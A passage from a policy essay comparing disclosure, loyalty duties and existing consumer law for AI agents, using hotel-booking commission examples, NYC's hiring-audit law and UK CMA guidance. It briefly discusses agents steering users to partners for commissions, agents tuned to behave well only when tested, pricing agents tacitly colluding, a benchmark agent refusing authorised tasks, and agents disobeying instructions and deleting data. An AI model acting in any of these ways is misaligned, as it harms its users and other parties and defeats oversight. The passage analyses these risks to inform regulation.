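4. *Records.* The agent keeps real-time records of its actions and gives them to the user on request, except for any that the user previously told it to delete.
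5. *Removal.* The FTC can deregister a company that breaches the duties or whose agent does. Platforms may refuse access to agents from unregistered companies.

The access rules address the problem in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, where identifying an agent would have made it easy to block. Under the draft, an agent would identify itself and receive a right of access in return. The platform could still set security standards, but it would have to file them with the FTC and report its reason whenever it used them to refuse an agent. The agent's company could appeal and would have 14 days, a provisional figure, to fix the problem. Platforms could charge for unusually heavy traffic, in proportion to its cost and risk.

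An agent that operates the user's own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, might avoid this system. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address such agents. A company that earns commissions might prefer to keep its agent in the browser rather than register it and accept a duty of loyalty.

### What each approach would allow

The draft does not ban commissions. Senator Mark Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says that companies could charge users a fee, show advertising that does not rely on tracking, or potentially earn money from affiliate links, provided the agent does not put its own interests above the user's. But users cannot waive the duties, whether by contract or by any form of consent. The approaches would therefore treat several bookings differently:

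| What the agent does | Disclosure alone | Stanford proposal, if extended to travel | Draft AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a partner's room at the lowest price and earns $20 | Lawful with notice | Lawful with notice | Probably lawful |
| Books the partner's $450 room when the same room costs $425 elsewhere | Lawful with notice | Breach if $25 is a material loss | Probably a breach, even with notice |
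| Books a $450 partner room with free cancellation over a $425 room without it | Lawful with notice | Depends on the user's interests | Depends on what the user asked for and could reasonably expect |
| Sells the traveller's itinerary to advertisers | Lawful with notice | Lawful with informed consent | Breach |

A traveller can presumably still choose the expensive room. Someone who sees both offers and picks the $450 one has told the agent which room to book. Ticking a box that accepts commissions in general is different, because the traveller has not chosen to pay $25 more for anything.

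The draft forbids actions that "benefit the custodial user agent", which it defines as software, but the $20 goes to the software's provider. A court would probably understand the intention, and the ban on foreseeable harm should cover the overpayment anyway. Adding "or its provider" would remove the doubt.

The duties also fall on the agent first. The company must take reasonable measures to make its agent comply, and the draft attributes violations to the company when they form "a pattern or practice". A company might escape a fine if its agent misreads one price, but should not if the agent sends thousands of travellers to the company's partners. This distinction is sensible for an enforcer, but it does not help a traveller who suffers a single expensive mistake.

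The records provision is more disappointing. An agent has to record the actions it took for the user, which might mean only the $450 payment. The draft does not expressly require it to record the $425 offer, even though the hidden alternative is the main reason to doubt disclosure. The FTC could add this requirement when it writes the detailed regulations.

The draft gives users no new right to sue. The FTC would enforce it and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. If a company steered 10,000 travellers and earned $20 from each, it would gain $200,000. A fine of $1,000 per traveller would total $10 million, which could deter steering even if the FTC caught only one company in 20.

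### What a duty of loyalty would cost

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to strain companies that depend on targeted advertising and to push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. The effect on a company that takes commissions depends on how often its partners are the best choice. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings, all through partners. The partner offers the lowest price in 700 of them and charges $25 more than another site in the other 300.

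| | Without the duty | With the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Overpayments by travellers | $7,500 | $0 |

The company loses $6,000. It could recover that by charging $6 per booking, and travellers as a group would still be $1,500 better off. Travellers for whom the partner site was already cheapest would pay the $6 and save nothing. A complete ban on commissions would cost the company all $20,000, so a duty of loyalty is the milder rule here.

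These numbers leave out the costs of registration, record-keeping and certification. A small company with few bookings would have to charge each customer more to cover them, which could favour the large platforms whose power the bill is supposed to limit. The draft lets companies begin with self-certification, which would lower the initial expense but also weaken the protection.

### Honest mistakes and hidden steering

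The strongest objections concern vagueness and proof. To show how ambiguous instructions can be, Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill does not settle who pays for such errors or when an agent's purchase legally binds its user.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) adds that people have conflicting preferences about price, quality, status and ethics. An agent often has to infer which matters most. If it books a partner hotel because it wrongly thinks the traveller values a famous brand, an investigator may struggle to tell the mistake from favouritism.

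One booking may be impossible to classify, but the paired tests described earlier can separate the two over many bookings. A regulator could offer the agent the same room at $425 and $450 and vary which site is the partner. The results for two imaginary agents might look like this:

| Type of agent | Times it books the $450 room when the partner charges $450 (100 tests) | Times it books the $450 room when the partner charges $425 (100 tests) |
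|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | 5 | 5 |
| Favours partners | 60 | 0 |

Random mistakes occur about equally often in both sets of tests, whereas favouritism appears only when the partner is more expensive. The comparison is harder when the rooms differ, because the regulator first has to decide how much free cancellation or a better location is worth. The company might also recognise the tests and make its agent avoid favouritism during them, so the test bookings would have to look ordinary.

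Goodman also thinks the technology is not ready for the system the draft describes. Developers cannot yet provide reliable records of why an agent acted, and when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to the agent responsible. Goodman does not consider this "fatal", provided that public institutions can push the technology forward, and points to steps Congress could take to develop auditing. This reply is persuasive for the simpler duties. The FTC could already use paired tests to enforce a ban on steering between identical rooms, while it waits for better ways to examine complicated choices.

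Advancing the technology would require specific deadlines and obligations. The draft gives NIST 180 days to identify or develop standards for verifying agents and recording their actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it doesn't then require companies to adopt those standards. They suggest making compliance a condition of registration, which would give companies a strong reason to help finish the work.

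Goodman is also concerned that an FTC under closer presidential control could use registration to favour some companies over others. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Independent certification would limit this risk somewhat, because a certified agent would have a legal presumption of compliance. The draft excludes any certification body that a single agent company or platform owns, controls or provides with most of its revenue. But a body with many customers could still earn all its income from the companies whose agents it certifies, and it might hesitate to fail them.

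### Testing agents for loyalty

Certification also needs a test of loyalty, and the early attempts are modest. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a benchmark with 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. The agent receives a contract stating its duties and a file setting out what the user has authorised, including spending limits and preferred sellers. Seven programs check its responses for specific behaviour, such as giving the user a chance to confirm a purchase. Another AI model then judges whether the whole response met the agent's duties.

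The agent in the published run used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. It passed the final judgment in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios (82.5%) and all seven business ones. It sometimes refused tasks that the user had authorised, which is a different failure from taking a kickback, so the consumer pass rate does not measure resistance to commercial pressure.

Only three scenarios tested whether a seller's payment influenced the agent's decision, two for consumers and one for a business. The agent passed all three, but this is very little evidence, because an agent that gave in to such payments half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. Greenwood acknowledges that the results describe this set of scenarios and do not establish how agents behave in general.

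The benchmark also uses a weaker idea of loyalty than Warner's draft. Greenwood's example of a measurable duty is that no payment from a seller may influence a recommendation "without disclosure". An agent could therefore recommend the $450 room and still pass if it disclosed the commission.

Greenwood's larger aim is for companies to accept specific duties in their contracts without waiting for courts or legislatures. In April 2026 Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none included a duty of loyalty. The terms generally left users to bear the risk of relying on the product. By contrast, companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal privilege that protects their clients' information.

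Law firms have the expertise and bargaining power to demand such terms. A traveller would have to read the contract, understand the promise and value it enough to pay for it. A company could make the promise easier to notice by advertising it, and the FTC could then pursue the company for deception if its agent favoured partners.

Testing would have to change as well. Greenwood's agent had a contract telling it to be loyal, so the benchmark measured how well a model follows that instruction. The agent in the hotel example, however, has instructions to prefer the partner site. A certification body would have to test the finished product with the company's own instructions and retest it whenever the company changed them.

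## Choosing, combining and enforcing the two kinds of rule

A duty of loyalty would protect travellers only if someone checked that companies obeyed it. Disclosure laws need checking just as much, as New York City learned from Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for differences by sex and race, and they must publish a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool.

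The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing the result, although the employer could still face a discrimination claim.

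Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for them in late 2023 as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 then advertising jobs in the city. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched until November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

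These numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers emailed to applicants.

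The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These employers had a reason not to publish, because a rejected applicant could use a poor result as evidence in a lawsuit.

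Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose an audit reports that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advanced, so the ratio of their rates is 0.84. If another 20 applicants who did not state their sex were women, and none of them advanced, the true rate for women is 42 of 120, or 35%. The ratio then falls to 0.70, which breaches the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide such a breach.

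At least one employer changed its behaviour. It told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Nobody knows whether its New York applicants were better off, because Local Law 144 does not require anyone to measure bias among human recruiters.

### What the Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

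The city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 came from lists of companies that researchers knew had published audits, so this check could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, since most of the test complaints never reached it. The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better complaint tracking and closer reviews of the audits, but it declined to develop ways of finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no power to do this, but the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it.

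The city could fix much of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a statement, even if only to say that it uses no such tool. A clerk could then spot a missing statement as a violation, and lying would be riskier than staying silent is now. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central register with a standard format. They spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

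### When breaking a rule pays

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if

gain from the breach > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

The chance of a penalty is the chance that regulators notice the breach, prove it and collect the fine. Bad publicity adds to the penalty, and many managers obey the law even when they could profit by breaking it. The condition therefore describes the companies that regulators need to worry about most.

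In the hotel example, suppose the travel company buys the partner site and so keeps the whole $25 that each traveller overpays. It then gains $2.5 million on 100,000 bookings. The penalty for steering is $10 million.

| Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Does steering pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million | Yes, by $2 million |
| 25% | $2.5 million | It breaks even |
| 40% | $4 million | No, it loses $1.5 million |

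If the chance of a penalty were 5%, the legislature would have to raise the penalty above $50 million to deter the company. Many companies could not pay that much, and a court might refuse to impose it over $25 overpayments. Raising the chance of a penalty is often more practical, and a good log can do this.

Suppose the regulator inspects 40% of booking companies. Without logs, inspectors rely on interviews and a few test bookings, and they detect steering in one inspection out of eight. A company that steers customers then has a 5% chance of being caught (0.4 × 0.125). With complete logs, inspectors would detect steering almost every time, because even a 1% sample would contain many of the overpriced bookings, and the chance of being caught would rise to nearly 40%. The ban on steering and the fine are the same in both cases, but they deter only the company that has to keep logs.

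The log requirement needs its own substantial penalty. If the fine is $10 million for steering and $100,000 for a missing log, a guilty company would pay less by deleting its log. The law could instead let a court assume that missing entries would have shown a breach, which would remove the advantage of deleting them.

Disclosure duties depend on the same condition. Under Local Law 144, fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting all year could cost up to $547,500. If the chance of that penalty is 5%, the expected cost is about $27,000. An employer with a bad audit would save money by hiding it if publishing it would add more than that to its expected legal bills. A high maximum fine does little if officials never impose it, as the unpunished failures to report drug-trial results also suggest.

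### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

A legislature could also rely on lawsuits to deter harm. The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

1. *Knowledge.* If companies understand their risks better than the regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
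2. *Ability to pay.* A company with $1 million has little reason to prevent a $100 million loss if the most it can lose is $1 million, so large harms call for regulation.
3. *Chance of a lawsuit.* Regulation is also better where victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because each has lost very little or cannot tell who caused the harm.
4. *Administrative costs.* Courts have no work to do until someone sues, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones.

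The third factor weighs against relying on liability for the $450 booking. If one traveller in 1,000 sued and recovered the $25, the company would pay out $2,500 on its 100,000 bookings and keep almost all of its $2.5 million. The first factor is more favourable to liability, because the company knows exactly how it configured its agent, but that knowledge makes liability useful only if the company expects to pay for the harm.

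*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed theoretically that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care. Regulators know too little about the risks, and companies facing only lawsuits expect to escape some of the cost, so using both is generally better.

Shavell compared liability with safety rules and did not consider disclosure as a third option. But disclosure changes two of the four factors. Regulators can learn about risks from incident reports, and victims can learn from a log that they have grounds to sue. Disclosure doesn't give a company more money to pay damages, so if an agent could cause losses far beyond its deployer's means, the law would need to limit what the agent can do or make the deployer buy insurance.

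### The case for transparency first

Regulators do not yet know what to forbid, because agents are new and their abilities change within months. A rule that seems sensible today, such as requiring approval for every action, may do harm. If companies first had to report incidents and keep logs, regulators could see which actions go wrong most often and write narrower rules. Disclosure duties are also usually easy to repeal if they prove mistaken, while a mistaken ban may destroy useful products before anyone sees their benefits.

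Shavell's first factor supports this position but does not settle whether to use disclosure or liability. Disclosure lets regulators learn about problems before victims go to court, and it leaves people free to choose where their preferences differ.

New York's experience is the best reason for doubt. After a year and a half of searching, researchers still could not tell how many employers used automated tools, let alone whether the law had reduced discrimination. A mandate meant to inform regulators has to produce complete and comparable records. It should also set a date by which the legislature must review them, because people bear whatever harm the agents cause during the learning phase, which may otherwise never end.

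### The case for conduct rules first

Information helps only people who receive it in time to act. Someone whose data an agent has deleted cannot use a notice to get it back. The owner of the cheaper hotel site and the investors who trade with a malfunctioning program never see the notice. Supporters of conduct rules can also reply that legislators don't need to understand everything about agents to know that some acts are dangerous. Legislators can conclude without two years of incident reports that software should not wipe a customer database without permission.

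The costs of being wrong are often lopsided too. A precaution is worthwhile if

chance of a mistake × size of the loss × share of mistakes the precaution stops > cost of the precaution

Suppose one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake that costs $500,000. The expected loss is $50 per deletion. If an employee paid $60 an hour takes two minutes to approve each deletion, approval costs $2. Even if hurried employees catch only one mistake in ten, approval prevents $5 of expected loss per deletion and is worth having. The same check on a $3 purchase would be a waste of time.

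This argument supports rules about specific acts, but it weakens as rules become broader. Legislators may be as likely to overlook people who would have benefited from a banned product as people harmed because a rule was missing.

### Whether existing law is enough

The third position is that agents need few new laws because existing laws already apply. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, comes closest to this position. According to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), consumer law applies whether a person or an AI makes a decision, and an agent that steers people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful.

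The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. This settles which of several companies has to obey the rules, a question that causes trouble elsewhere. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Because the law requires businesses to treat people fairly, it doesn't need a definition of an AI agent that developers could design around.

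Existing law can also work quickly. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on November 24, 2026, after several weeks of discussions with the CMA. Those discussions led Meta to make its terms and conditions fairer to consumers (CMA, 2026). A new statute could hardly have achieved that before the launch. But the CMA's announcement did not describe the changes, and fairer terms do not show that Muse behaves well.

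The CMA has worked on agents with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). All four agree that most agents fall within existing UK frameworks, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). In October they published a joint statement on how those frameworks apply to personal agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026).

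The regulators have also expressed doubts. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that in April the forum warned of agents blurring liability, consent and user control. These positions are compatible, because a law can apply to an agent even if officials have no good way of supervising it. In November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers to set out what it expects of companies that launch personal agents. In a passage quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), it complained that some companies had not consulted regulators early or openly enough, so the talks with Meta may not be typical.

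A fairness duty must also satisfy the deterrence condition. Suppose a company with a turnover of £20 million gains £2.5 million by steering its customers. The maximum fine is £2 million, which is less than the gain. If the company also has to repay its customers, the total is £4.5 million, but steering is still profitable on average unless the chance of a penalty is above about 56%. In its March guidance, the CMA tells businesses to monitor their agents but doesn't specify which actions to log, so investigators may struggle to make a penalty that likely.

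The CMA also relies partly on users to protect themselves. It encourages them to check an agent's settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and to consider starting slowly. This is good advice, but people who do not open software licences may not regularly check an agent's settings either.

Consumer law also does little for the cheaper hotel site that loses a booking. Loosemore points out that people will use agents to deal with public services too, and that no senior figure in the UK government had published a position on how the state should respond. An agent's mistake in a benefits claim could leave someone without an income, and rules designed for shopping may not provide a suitable remedy.

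### Applying the tests to five agents

Each position is stronger for some agents than for others, depending largely on whether a warning would arrive in time, whether money could repair the harm, and who else might suffer.

| Agent | Could a warning help the person at risk? | Could money repair the harm? | Who else could suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Yes, if the agent stops before it pays | Usually | Rival sellers |
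| Trading agent | Rarely, because trades are too fast | Only if the company or owner can pay | Other investors |
| Hiring screen | Rarely, because applicants cannot see the pattern | Partly | The employer, if it misses good candidates |
| Companion chatbot | Not reliably during a crisis | Not if the user dies | The user's family |
| Agent that can delete company data | Yes, before the deletion | Only partly, if there is no backup | Customers whose data it deletes |

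**The shopping agent** has the strongest case for disclosure, but disclosure isn't enough by itself. In an example from the CMA's guidance, a service that uses an agent to find the cheapest matching deal should prominently disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. Those facts help a traveller choose between rooms that differ. For identical rooms, a ban on steering is simple enough to enforce with logs that include the offers the agent rejected. UK law may already prohibit such steering, so the UK mainly needs a duty to keep the logs.

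**A trading agent** needs limits that apply before each trade, like those the market access rule requires for brokers. Its mistakes affect strangers, and a small firm's agent could lose far more than the firm owns, so Shavell's second factor counts strongly against relying on lawsuits. Agents that invest ordinary people's savings raise the related problem of consumer protection. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, wants agents to have clear limits for this purpose.

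Limits on individual trades would not stop several firms' agents from learning to avoid competing. The CMA warns that this could happen among agents that set prices, even if the companies never communicate. Each price might look reasonable by itself, so a regulator would have to compare records from several firms to see the pattern. Only the regulator should receive those records, because publishing them could help the agents coordinate.

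An AI hiring screen can harm job applicants. Telling them that AI is used does little to protect them, because few are in a position to turn down a job opening and discrimination can be detected only by comparing many applicants. The law therefore has to forbid the discrimination itself. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), Illinois has required notices about AI and prohibited its discriminatory use in employment decisions since January 2026.

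Audits would help enforce such a ban if every employer had to file them with a regulator. An impact ratio below 0.8 could trigger an investigation without automatically counting as a violation, because a small sample can produce a low ratio by chance. Software vendors should have duties too, because Local Law 144 binds only employers, who often lease their tools and cannot see the training data. Legislators might also protect employers from some penalties if they report a bad result promptly and fix the tool. This would give employers more reason to report honestly, but it should not prevent applicants who have already missed out on a job from suing.

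Disclosure seems least able to prevent the worst harm with **companion chatbots**, and compensation cannot undo a death. The crisis protocols that twelve American states require are therefore a reasonable starting point. A regulator could test them with scripted conversations, including some that give only indirect hints of danger. If a chatbot misses 5% of those hints, 100 such scripts should reveal about five failures.

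Regulators have a stronger case for learning first when the rules are less urgent, such as how often to remind users that they are talking to AI. Companies could report how often their protocols activate and how often users open the crisis line's number. Regulators would learn more from full conversation logs, but these would also expose some of the most private things people write. Users who feared this might stop confiding in the chatbot or seek out one that ignores the law.

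**An agent that can delete company data** may need less regulation than the danger suggests. If a company's agent destroys only the company's own files, the company bears the loss, and it knows far better than a regulator which files matter. It can buy a safer agent or keep backups. It may not know how often the agent disobeys instructions, but the law could require the developer to disclose this. Unlike most travellers, a business buyer may have technical staff who can read such a disclosure and negotiate over it.

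The argument changes when the files belong to customers, who did not choose the agent and cannot check the backups. The law could then require human approval for permanent deletions, or it could require companies to keep deleted data recoverable for 30 days, with exceptions for people who want their own information erased sooner. Unlike the approval requirement, the recovery period works even if an employee approves the deletion without reading it, and it gives the company time to find the mistake in the log and reverse it.
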